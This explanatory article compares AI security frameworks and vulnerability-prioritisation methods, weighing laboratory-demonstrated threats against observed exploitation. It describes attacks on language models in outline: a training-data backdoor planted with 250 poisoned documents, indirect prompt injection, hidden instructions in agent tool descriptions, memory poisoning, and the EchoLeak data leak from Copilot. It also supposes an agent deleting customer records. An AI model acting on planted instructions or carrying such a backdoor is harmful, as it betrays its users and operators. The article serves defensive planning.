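# Anticipated and observed threats in AI security frameworks

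## What AI security frameworks list, and the decisions behind a list

An AI security framework is a published list, catalogue, taxonomy or rule that names threats to AI systems. Organisations' security teams use these frameworks to plan defences and decide what to test and what to fix first. Standards bodies, companies, non-profit foundations and legislatures all write them, but disagree about which threats to include and how to order them. Some add an attack as soon as researchers show that it can work, while others want to order threats by what attackers are known to do.

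An experiment from October 2025 shows where anticipated and observed threats differ. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and mixed a few corrupted documents into the training data. Each corrupted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears. A model with this backdoor produces gibberish after the trigger but otherwise writes normally.

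The researchers trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and varied the number of corrupted documents. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough for the attack to work at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger training set protects a developer much less than people had supposed.

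The paper reports no victim, and the researchers attacked models they had built themselves. They put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether a stranger's web pages would survive the collection and filtering that come before commercial training. Gibberish is also a fairly mild harm, and they chose it partly because they could measure it during training. In a smaller experiment, they gave an existing chat model a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The paper shows that the attack is possible and needs surprisingly few documents, but not whether anyone is trying it. Anyone compiling a list of threats has to decide whether that is enough to include it.

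### Threats, attacks and incidents

The terms vulnerability, threat, attack and incident have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, in this case training models on web text that strangers can edit. A threat is the possibility that someone will exploit a weakness and do harm. An attack is a deliberate attempt to do so or, more loosely, the method used. An incident is a harmful event that has happened, whether an attacker caused it or the system failed on its own.

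Souly and colleagues demonstrated a vulnerability and a method of attack. They did not document an incident or observed exploitation, which means a real attacker using an attack against a real target. Anyone who wants to count observed exploitation has to use incident records, which are databases of vulnerabilities and harms.

Five attacks come up again and again in the frameworks:

- In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a working model misreads it, often without a person noticing anything odd. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and a well-known one is a stop sign that a vision system takes for a speed limit sign.
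- In poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns, or with the model's own parameters. The effect usually appears later, once people are using the model.
- In model extraction, an attacker tries to learn the private details of a model, such as its architecture or parameters. Sending queries and studying the answers can be enough.
- In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the data came from the patients of one clinic, a "yes" already reveals something private.
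- In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text or other input that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions in place of its operator's or user's. The attacker can type the text into a chat, or leave it in a web page or document that the model will later read for somebody else.

All five are model-level attacks, which work through the model's own learning or behaviour. Attackers can also exploit conventional flaws in an AI product, which are weaknesses that ordinary software shares, such as missing access control or an unpatched library. Not every framework covers both model-level attacks and conventional flaws.

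### Four kinds of framework

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list called the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) presents the August 2026 edition as a guide to the most critical risks facing applications built on large language models (LLMs), and credits hundreds of experts and research on thousands of real incidents. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists prompt injection first and data and model poisoning fifth. Because the list is limited to ten entries, adding a threat requires dropping another or merging two.

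MITRE ATLAS has no such limit. It is a catalogue of attacker techniques from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, and is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. ATLAS is organised into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* reports 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release. MITRE (2023) said the catalogue was based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who are testers acting as attackers. One observed attack defeated a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority and caused losses of over $77 million. ATLAS therefore includes attacks that have not had victims as well as those that have. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that since September 2025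 MITRE has graded the evidence behind each technique, from laboratory result to real incident.

The third kind is a taxonomy drawn from research literature. The example is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) based it on a literature review, discussions with experts and their own research. They sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy includes an attack, roughly, if researchers have studied it widely and it currently works. It also covers white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model. They concede that this is a very strong assumption, and say the main reason to analyse such attacks is to test systems "against worst-case adversaries".

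Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, which they say depends on the application. Following their document is voluntary.

Companies will have to follow Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, the category on which the Act places its heaviest duties short of a ban. Paragraph 5 requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. For weaknesses specific to AI, the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page calls for measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Model extraction and membership inference would presumably count as confidentiality attacks.

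Prompt injection, first on the OWASP list, is not named there. The general duty at the start of the paragraph seems broad enough to cover it, and the phrase about inputs designed to make a model err may cover it too, but a company would have to infer this itself. A legislature cannot revise its list as easily as MITRE, which now updates ATLAS every month.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 15. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used for biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendment also lets the Commission limit the requirements for some of those products if the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.

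### Naming, ranking and requiring

Inclusion means different things in these four documents. Each entry reflects up to three decisions: naming the threat, which gives it an entry and a definition; ranking it above or below other threats; and requiring a defence, which obliges somebody to act or face a penalty or a failed audit.

NIST only names threats, while OWASP also ranks them. The EU AI Act names threats and requires measures against them, but Article 15 lists data poisoning alongside confidentiality attacks without indicating which matters more. Its only guidance on priority is the phrase "where appropriate".

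These decisions also have different consequences. Naming a threat takes up some of the reader's attention. Ranking it highly moves money and staff towards it and, if the budget is fixed, away from other threats. A requirement binds every organisation in its scope, including those unlikely to face the threat.

So a person can consistently want a threat named early and oppose ranking it early. For example, a security manager at a company that further trains a chat model on customer conversations might have read about the 250 documents and want poisoning in every catalogue. Her engineers could then look it up and ask the model's supplier where its training data came from. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) makes a similar point in recommending ATLAS. It has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But the manager may have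 only one spare engineer this quarter, know of no company like hers that has suffered a poisoning attack, and have several internal tools that still lack proper access control. She would object to a ranking that put poisoning first, and object more strongly to a rule that required her to buy a poisoning detector.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter MITRE built to let users separate emerging threats from mature ones. MITRE can then list a technique early and let each user decide how much priority to give it.

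In practice the three decisions overlap. Real Python notes that security teams use the OWASP list as a coverage checklist. A company that requires every entry to be checked off makes each one a requirement, whether or not OWASP intended that. Naming a threat in a list of ten is also a kind of ranking, because it places that threat above all those left out. Someone who objects to an entry may be objecting to how readers will use it.

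### The two policies

Anticipatory inclusion is the policy of listing an attack because analysis or research shows it to be possible, before any attacker is known to have used it. The argument for it, in its strongest form, is that defences take time to design and install, and some, such as checks on training data, are hard to add later. Attackers can read the same papers as defenders and choose when to act. If a list includes an attack only after someone is known to have used it, the warning comes too late for the first victims, and perhaps for many more if the attack is hard to notice.

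Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, come close to this position. They criticize regulations for addressing past threats while new capabilities keep appearing, and they want a framework that measures existing risks and anticipates emerging ones. Their taxonomy for Cisco, the network equipment company, has 40 attack techniques and 112 subtechniques.

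Evidence-driven ranking orders threats by how often, or how harmfully, they appear in records of real events. The strongest argument for it starts from the fact that no organisation can defend against everything, so each needs to know what to do first. A research paper shows what skilled people can achieve with time, money and convenient access, but not what attackers will bother to do when an easier route is open. Records of real events are incomplete, but they contain information about attackers' choices that no laboratory can supply. On this view, a threat should rank higher when the records show it doing harm, and not just because someone has demonstrated it impressively.

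*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) orders the threats in each category by prevalence, using OWASP's frequency assessments and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. It also sorts 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025, 81 of them as misuse, 36 as unreliable outputs and 7 as supply chain problems. It classes poisoning as a high-impact, low-frequency risk. Misuse includes deepfakes and disinformation, which people use against one another, as well as prompt injection, which targets the AI system, so the 81 cases are not all attacks on AI systems.

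Anticipatory inclusion determines which threats a framework lists, and evidence-driven ranking determines their order, so a long catalogue could follow both policies by listing the 250-document attack and ranking it low. The policies conflict when the list is short, when experts rank a threat high because of what they expect attackers to do next, or when a legislature attaches legal duties to the listed threats.

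Each policy also needs a threshold. Supporters of anticipatory inclusion have to decide how realistic an experiment must be before showing that an attack is possible matters to a defender. A backdoor in models that researchers trained to have one is weaker evidence than a successful attack on a product in daily use. Supporters of evidence-driven ranking have to decide what counts as a real event, including whether to count a hired tester's break-in to a live system.

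## Grades of evidence, from laboratory result to real attack

Evidence about attacks on AI ranges from "hypothetical" to "seen", and most of it lies between the two. An attack may exist only as an argument on paper. It may work on a small model that researchers trained for the purpose, on a realistic copy of a commercial product, or on the product itself. Or somebody may have used it on a company that never agreed to a test. Authors who allow only two categories have to assign every intermediate case to one of them, which is why a hired tester's break-in to a live system is hard to classify.

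The grades that MITRE introduced in September 2025 avoid this choice. They appear in the ATLAS data in a field called Technique Maturity, which has three values:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

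MITRE's *ATLAS* (July 2026 release) uses all three grades within a single technique, the poisoning of tools that AI agents use. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling other software. An attacker can poison a tool's code so that, for example, an email tool sends each message as asked but quietly blind-copies the attacker. This variant is graded Realized. An attacker can also hide instructions in the description that tells the model what the tool is for, which the model may read in full while the user sees only part of it. This variant is graded Demonstrated. Putting the instructions in the results that the tool returns is so far graded only Feasible. Checking every tool before connecting it gives a company some protection against all three variants, so the grades make little difference to what the company should do in this case.

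### The counts in July 2026

The July release (version 2026.07) contains 178 graded entries, made up of 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques (narrower variants of a technique). Its newest entries date from 31 July 2026. These counts change with each monthly release.

| Grade | Techniques | Sub-techniques | All entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 5 | 13 | 18 | Running up a victim's bill for AI services; reconstructing training data from a model's confidence scores |
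| Demonstrated | 51 | 41 | 92 | Planting content in the documents that a model searches before it answers; indirect prompt injection |
| Realized | 45 | 23 | 68 | Copying a private model by querying it; jailbreaking, which means getting a language model past its safety rules |

Just over half of the techniques in the catalogue are graded Demonstrated. Someone has made them work on a realistic system, but MITRE does not record any attacker using them on an AI system in a real incident.

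Of the five attacks that recur across the frameworks, evasion, training data poisoning, model extraction and prompt injection have reached the top grade, Realized. Membership inference is still Feasible. The grade for prompt injection varies by type: direct injection, through the chat itself, is Realized, while indirect injection, through a web page or document, is Demonstrated. Indirect injection is the type that lets a stranger turn somebody else's assistant against its user, and a reader who checked only the main entry would overestimate the evidence of its real use.

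The breadth of an entry affects its grade elsewhere too. One real incident within a technique seems to be enough to make the whole technique Realized, and in the July data no sub-technique has a higher grade than the technique above it. About 45% of techniques are Realized, compared with 30% of sub-techniques. If MITRE split its entries into narrower ones, the share graded Realized would probably fall, even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

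This could mislead someone who looks up training data poisoning in ATLAS. The entry covers altered labels, manipulated user feedback and hidden backdoors, and it is graded Realized. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents would be only Feasible on its own, since they tested it on models they controlled. The security manager whose company further trains a chat model might see "Realized" and conclude that attackers already plant backdoors of this kind. Publishing a poisoned dataset for others to train on has a separate entry, graded Demonstrated, which is closer to what she read about.

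Many entries also describe preparation for an attack. For example, setting up accounts under a false identity is classed as Realized, and reading journals and conference papers for clues about a target's models is classed as Feasible, although it needs no laboratory demonstration. The 68 Realized entries therefore considerably outnumber the ways in which anyone has attacked an AI model.

The maturity filter that Cunningham and Dotter announced in May 2026 works on the matrix, the grid in which ATLAS displays its techniques, and is useful for seeing only what attackers have done. But they call the less mature threats "emerging", which is the wrong word for much of the lowest grade, Feasible. Half of its 18 entries, including membership inference, date from May 2021. Membership inference would be graded Feasible whether attackers have found no profit in it for five years or some have used it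 undetected, which is possible because the method can consist of ordinary-looking queries that leave no file missing and cause no system to fail.

Newer entries give some indication of how quickly evidence of real use arrives. In the September 2025 release, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques for AI agents, developed with the security company Zenity. By July 2026, one of them, making an agent use its own tools to send data to an attacker, was graded Realized, and the other 14 were graded Demonstrated. This is a small sample over a short period. The grades can also lag behind events. Poisoning an assistant's memory, one of the 14, was still graded Demonstrated in July, although Microsoft had reportedly confirmed real cases in February. MITRE has started to produce quick analyses of major AI incidents, which Cunningham and Dotter call Rapid Response Reports, and these may shorten the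 delay.

### The stricter rule of ATT&CK

ATLAS needs grades because it includes techniques on weaker evidence than the older ATT&CK does. MITRE (2026) described ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so readers can generally assume that attackers have used the techniques in it, although that wording leaves room for exceptions. For a technique in ATLAS, they can assume only that someone has made it work, and they have to check the grade to find out who.

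In the October 2026 version of ATT&CK, MITRE added techniques that focus on AI or use it, along with campaigns against American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A technique that involves AI can therefore appear in either catalogue, and the two entries may rest on different kinds of evidence.

If ATLAS strictly required observed use, it would keep its 68 Realized entries and remove the other 110. The removed entries would include indirect prompt injection, the planting of content in a company's searchable documents, and most of the agent techniques from September 2025. Some of the remaining entries would be familiar from ordinary security, such as the abuse of valid accounts and attacks on public-facing websites.

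Such a rule would have left even less in the catalogue when the project was young. ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning from October 2020. In July 2022 it had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, according to release notes kept in the older project's code repository (MITRE, 2022). Fourteen of the 16 tactics came from ATT&CK. MITRE had 13 cases to draw on and accepted demonstrations as evidence alongside real attacks, so it could not have filled a catalogue from observed exploitation alone.

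By September 2025 MITRE counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in ATLAS. The catalogue had more than doubled since the earlier notes, but it still had about one case study for every three or four techniques and sub-techniques. This is mild evidence against the suspicion that MITRE pads ATLAS with ever more speculative attacks, though it doesn't show how many of the cases were real attacks.

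### Cases that are hard to grade

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

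By MITRE's definitions, EchoLeak is Demonstrated, because it worked on a realistic system and no threat actor is known to have used it. Two techniques it combined have the same grade in the July data. One is indirect prompt injection, and the other is making a model include in its answer an image whose web address contains private data, so that the user's software sends the data to the attacker when it loads the image.

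Demonstrated is the right grade for EchoLeak, but it is too broad because it doesn't separate attacks on realistic systems from attacks on live ones. A technique can also earn the grade when a red team uses it against a mock-up the team built itself. EchoLeak worked on a product that companies were already using, with Microsoft's own defences in place, and an attacker who had found it first could have used it without further development. A defender has good reason to treat these two cases differently.

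The scale has no grade for accidents. Suppose an AI agent misreads a request to tidy a database and deletes the customer records. ATLAS has a Realized technique for attackers who make an agent destroy data, and the logs might look the same after the accident as after an attack. But the accident had no threat actor behind it, so it cannot count as a realized attack, and it was neither research nor a red-team exercise. It is still better evidence than many experiments that a working agent can do this kind of damage, and an attacker who reads about it learns something useful. Grading is harder if nobody can establish whether an outsider influenced the agent. The deletion would count on the scale as strong evidence if an attacker intended it and as no evidence otherwise, and the logs may not show which is true.

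A technique that attackers have used once gets the same grade as one they use every day. For poisoned tool code, MITRE cites a single case, a backdoored connector for the email service Postmark that stole users' emails, and that is enough to make the technique Realized. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into a victim's systems, is also Realized. The grades show whether attackers have used a technique, but not how often or how much harm followed, so anyone who wants to rank the 68 Realized entries needs information from elsewhere.

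Old techniques applied to new kinds of system cause the opposite problem. OS credential dumping, the extraction of passwords and other login details from a computer's memory or storage, has long been a standard step in attacks on ordinary networks and has its own entry in ATT&CK. ATLAS grades it only as Demonstrated, probably because Realized requires an incident that targeted an AI-enabled system. More than a dozen other entries with a counterpart in ATT&CK also fall short of Realized, including the theft of web session cookies and the escape from an isolated environment to its host machine. A technique graded Demonstrated may therefore already be common in attacks on other systems, as credential dumping is.

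MITRE's grade for deepfake-assisted phishing is harder to explain. It is Feasible, the lowest grade, yet the entry cites about a dozen reports of real attempts and frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE gives the grade Realized to another technique, in which attackers use language models to write malicious commands. Its example is APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, which used a publicly hosted model in a malware campaign. As far as that entry shows, AI was the attacker's tool and not the target, so the fact that deepfake frauds target people rather than AI-enabled systems doesn't seem to explain their lower grade. The deepfake entry dates only from April 2026, and perhaps nobody has reviewed its grade yet. For now, a user who filters for Realized techniques will miss deepfake-assisted phishing.

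### Which systems the tests covered

Even a correct grade doesn't show what sort of system an attack worked on. This matters most for AI agents, which vary a great deal. One company may run a single assistant with access to a calendar, while another may run a group of agents that hand work to each other and share a memory. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a September 2026 survey by Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, records the sort of system attacked.

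A review of 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 describes each threat by four properties, written as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩. S is the surface affected, such as the agent's memory or its tools. B is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, P is the security property it violates, and A is the set of architectures on which researchers have tried it. A threat can have several labels for each property. This suits attacks on agents, which may enter in one place and do their damage in another. For example, hostile text from an outside tool may distort an agent's reasoning, stay in its memory and cause an unauthorised action later. The notation lists the elements of such an attack but not the order in which they occur.

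If the last property, A, contains only single-agent systems, the reviewed studies did not test the threat on a group of agents. Baek and colleagues warn that a missing architecture does not imply that the threat cannot arise there. A company that runs ten cooperating agents could mistake this gap in the research for a sign of safety, or it could wrongly assume that any attack that works on one agent will work on ten. Without a test, nobody knows whether a second agent would catch a malicious instruction or trust it more because it came from another agent.

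The 22 studies examined here each carried out at least one concrete attack on an agent and released material for others to inspect, such as code, attack prompts or data. Most of this evidence concerns attacks on prompts and reasoning, memory, and tools, and most of it comes from single agents. The studies give less coverage to attacks that unfold over a long time, exploit the interaction between people and agents, or spread through complex groups of agents. They also measure success in different ways, so a higher success rate in one study does not necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

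Baek and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps are in the 22 studies and may not exist in the field as a whole. A good experiment with no public code would not have qualified. They also examined 11 security benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, but ten are associated with studies already in the group, so the benchmarks add little independent support. They left out general attacks on language models unless a study had tested them through something specific to agents, such as planning or memory, so the 250-document experiment would not have qualified either.

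Some threats have even less evidence than a Feasible technique in ATLAS. Baek and colleagues point out that surveys, threat models and practitioners' frameworks can name threats that nobody has systematically tried against a working agent. MITRE's three grades do not cover these threats, because even Feasible requires that the technique has worked somewhere. But anticipatory inclusion allows an author to list an attack based on analysis alone. A framework that does so needs a fourth grade, below Feasible, so that readers can tell an untested argument from a laboratory result.

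## The case for ranking threats by observed exploitation

The argument for evidence-driven ranking comes from ordinary software security, where defenders have far more records of attacks than they do for AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Defenders know of more weaknesses than they can fix.
2. Attackers use only a small share of those weaknesses.
3. Attackers tend to go back to weaknesses that have worked before.
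4. So defenders should start with the weaknesses that the records show attackers using.

The records depend on a numbering system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A publicly known flaw in a particular product normally gets a CVE number, which security tools and databases can all use to refer to it.

### More flaws than repairs

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites data from hundreds of companies, which repaired a median of 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities a month. A quarter of the companies repaired less than 6.6%. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST paper, Mell and Spring (2025) explain that repairs are expensive because a company has to test each patch with its own software, and some flaws need manual work instead of a patch. They add that a repair rate of about 16% would be no problem if those repairs always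 included the roughly 5% of flaws that attackers use.

AI might make this work cheaper. *FORGE* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that tries to exploit published flaws for about $1.50 each, or roughly $72,000 for all the flaws published in a year. But for now, defenders still have to choose which flaws to repair, because learning that a flaw is exploitable doesn't fix it and AI is also finding new ones. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) notes that by February 2026 Anthropic had reported more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, found with a single model.

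### How many flaws attackers use

The best-known record is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry. The flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier. Failed attempts and attacks on honeypots (decoy computers set up to attract attackers) count as exploitation, but scanning, security research and published proof-of-concept code do not. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that researchers disclosed and Microsoft fixed without any known victim, would fail the second condition.

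0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in early December 2026. That is about 0.6% of the roughly 318,000 published CVEs, but CISA lists only flaws that matter to American government systems or critical infrastructure. VulnCheck's wider list has 4,599 entries, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

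Networks of sensors give higher figures. Jacobs and colleagues combined data from four such networks and found attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%, between July 2016 and December 2022. Empirical Security maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public forecast of which flaws attackers will use. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that random guessing would have scored about 0.025 in the company's test of 4 May 2026. If the company used the same kind of measure as for an earlier version, that score is the share of flaws exploited in the test period, about 2.5%.

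The share therefore varies with the length of the period and with who collects the data, but it is small in every count. The counts are also too low, because most of the sensors detect attacks by matching them to known patterns and miss any attack for which nobody has written a pattern.

A more serious objection is that attackers may exploit a small share of flaws only because doing so has taken skilled work. The agents in *FORGE* succeeded at about the same rate whether EPSS rated a flaw likely or unlikely to attract attackers. This suggests that many neglected flaws are exploitable, and that attackers haven't needed them or haven't had time to use them. If AI does the work cheaply, attackers may exploit many more.

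There are some signs that exploitation is increasing. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the catalogue by 27 November 2026, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025. Most of the difference arose after July. The number of published flaws is also growing, so this doesn't show that attackers are using a larger share of them. Still, defenders shouldn't assume that 2.5% or 6.4% will stay constant.

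### Whether attackers come back

Mell and Spring give five reasons why past exploitation of a vulnerability makes future exploitation more likely. Past exploitation shows that the vulnerability is useful to attackers, that they can build a working attack, that they can reach the vulnerability in real systems, and that security systems can detect the attack. Attackers with a working tool also have little reason to stop using it. Mell and Spring cite a finding that 66% of exploits target vulnerabilities at least five years old.

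Detection differs from the other points because it makes defenders more likely to observe the next attack without making the attack itself more likely. Some of the apparent persistence in the records may therefore come from defenders watching for attacks they have already seen.

Ranking by past exploitation also works poorly for new flaws, because the record is good evidence only about the flaws it contains. KBY Technologies found that 231 of the 324 additions in 2026, or 71%, had a CVE number from the same year. A ranking drawn up in January from past exploitation could not have included most of them. This doesn't mean that attackers have abandoned old flaws, since a flaw already in the catalogue cannot be added again.

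### Forecasts and estimates

EPSS is meant to fill that gap by giving each numbered flaw a probability, updated daily, that exploitation will be observed in the next 30 days. Its developers chose 30 days because companies tend to plan repairs about a month ahead. Version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, used 1,477 inputs, including the product's supplier, the age and type of the flaw, words in its description, published exploit code, discussion on social media, and whether the flaw was in KEV.

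The developers of EPSS train its model on sensor records of past exploitation but don't give it those records as an input because, according to Mell and Spring, they found that doing so made the model rely too heavily on the past. As a result, EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used, and the EPSS documentation advises users to put evidence of exploitation ahead of the score. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* quotes similar advice from Anthropic, which tells security teams to patch the KEV list first and then everything above a chosen EPSS score.

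Outsiders can't fully check EPSS forecasts. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues note in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) that the organisation behind EPSS publishes its general methods and results but not the underlying data or the model.

Mell and Spring's own proposal, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), looks backward. It estimates the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a flaw, whether or not it is in KEV. The calculation divides the flaw's history into 30-day windows and takes the EPSS score at the start of each:

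LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the score for the first window, p₂ for the second, and so on, with the last score reduced if its window is shorter than 30 days. Each bracket is the chance of seeing no exploitation in that window, and multiplying them gives the chance of seeing none in any window. Three windows at 10% each, for example, give 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 16%, but after 20 windows its LEV was 70%. The formula uses "greater than or equal to" because EPSS scores are too low once exploitation has begun.

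Using this method, Mell and Spring estimated that 1.5% of flaws published since March 2023 had been exploited, and 14.6% of all CVEs, although the second figure depends on older, less accurate scores. They acknowledge that LEV has an unknown margin of error, because the exploitation data needed to test it isn't public. A small but consistent error in EPSS would also build up over many windows. LEV is probably more useful for estimating how many exploited flaws a catalogue is missing than for identifying them. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 10% included less than 60% of the flaws in KEV.

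### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures help to compare rules for choosing which vulnerabilities to fix. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) defines coverage as the proportion of exploited vulnerabilities that a rule selects, and efficiency as the proportion of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Statisticians call these recall and precision.

Suppose a company has 1,000 weaknesses and attackers will exploit 50 of them. One rule selects every flaw with a high severity score. The usual score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and describes how bad a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to use it. The other rule selects flaws that attackers have already used or that have a high forecast of exploitation. The numbers are invented:

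| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 500 | 38 | 38 ÷ 50 = 76% | 38 ÷ 500 = 7.6% |
| Exploitation | 80 | 36 | 36 ÷ 50 = 72% | 36 ÷ 80 = 45% |

With unlimited time, the company should prefer the severity rule, which catches two more of the exploited flaws. But suppose it can repair 155 flaws a month, close to the median rate. If it works through the severity list in no particular order, it will fix about 12 exploited flaws in the first month. If it follows the exploitation rule, it will fix all 36 exploited flaws on that rule's list and have time for 75 other repairs. If it fixed only ten flaws already known to be exploited, and attackers exploited all ten again, its efficiency would be 100% but its coverage only 20%.

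Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more meant fixing 50.7% of all flaws. This covered 74.6% of the exploited flaws, but only about 6% of the flaws fixed were exploited. Choosing flaws by EPSS gave roughly the same coverage while fixing 6% of all flaws, and 47% of those were exploited. Empirical Security maintains EPSS, so it was testing its own model.

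An independent test gave less impressive results. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) used each system's scores from 30 days after a flaw's publication to select 5% of the flaws, then checked which flaws CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days. Among flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, EPSS selected 16 of the 40 later additions and CVSS selected 5. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS selected 3 of 11 and CVSS selected 4, though breaking ties in the CVSS scores differently could have reversed that order. Both systems missed the same 21 of the 40 and the same 6 of the 11.

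The 2025 result is fairly good evidence that exploitation forecasts beat severity scores, and the 2026 sample is too small to overturn it. But the forecasts missed more than half of the flaws, which is a serious weakness, and they came late for many others. CISA had already listed 92 flaws from the 2025 group by the day of the test, more than twice as many as it added in the following 180 days.

### When the record is not enough

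Even a perfect forecast of exploitation would not be enough to decide what to fix first, because that also depends on how much harm an attack would do and whether a given company is exposed. CISA has changed its rules accordingly. The earlier directive required federal agencies to fix every flaw in KEV, usually within two weeks. CISA (2026) replaced this in June with a scheme that considers whether the flaw is in KEV, whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them.

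The decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* can now place a flaw outside CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog ahead of one listed there. An agency has three days to fix an unlisted flaw if it is on a public system, attackers can automate the attack, and success would give them total control. It has 14 days to fix a listed flaw on an internal system if the attack is hard to automate. CISA, which keeps the best-known record of exploitation, therefore treats exploitation as strong evidence of urgency, but no longer as the only test.

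### What carries over to AI

These tools need an identified product and a numbered flaw, and KEV also needs a remedy. Prompt injection often has none of the three. It arises because a language model reads its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, so any assistant that reads strangers' emails is exposed to some degree, whoever made it. No supplier can remove the problem with an update. A particular flaw in one product can be numbered and patched, as with EchoLeak, but the next product may have the same weakness by another route.

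CISA's definition of exploitation is another obstacle because it requires an actor to have executed malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. A plain-English instruction hidden in an email may not qualify. AI software does appear in KEV, but for flaws such as the path traversal bug in MONAI Label, a medical-imaging tool. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* shows that CISA added that bug in November 2026.

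EPSS has similar limits. It cannot score a weakness that has no CVE number, and its sensors mostly detect fixed patterns, while an attacker can reword a prompt injection endlessly. The security manager with one spare engineer could use EPSS to rank the unpatched libraries around her chat model, but not to decide whether poisoning belongs on the same list.

The claim that attackers use only a small share of known weaknesses also means something different when the list contains types of attack. A CVE describes one flaw in one product, whereas an ATLAS entry may cover thousands of possible flaws. The fact that realized entries make up 38% of ATLAS is therefore not evidence that AI systems are under heavier attack than ordinary software.

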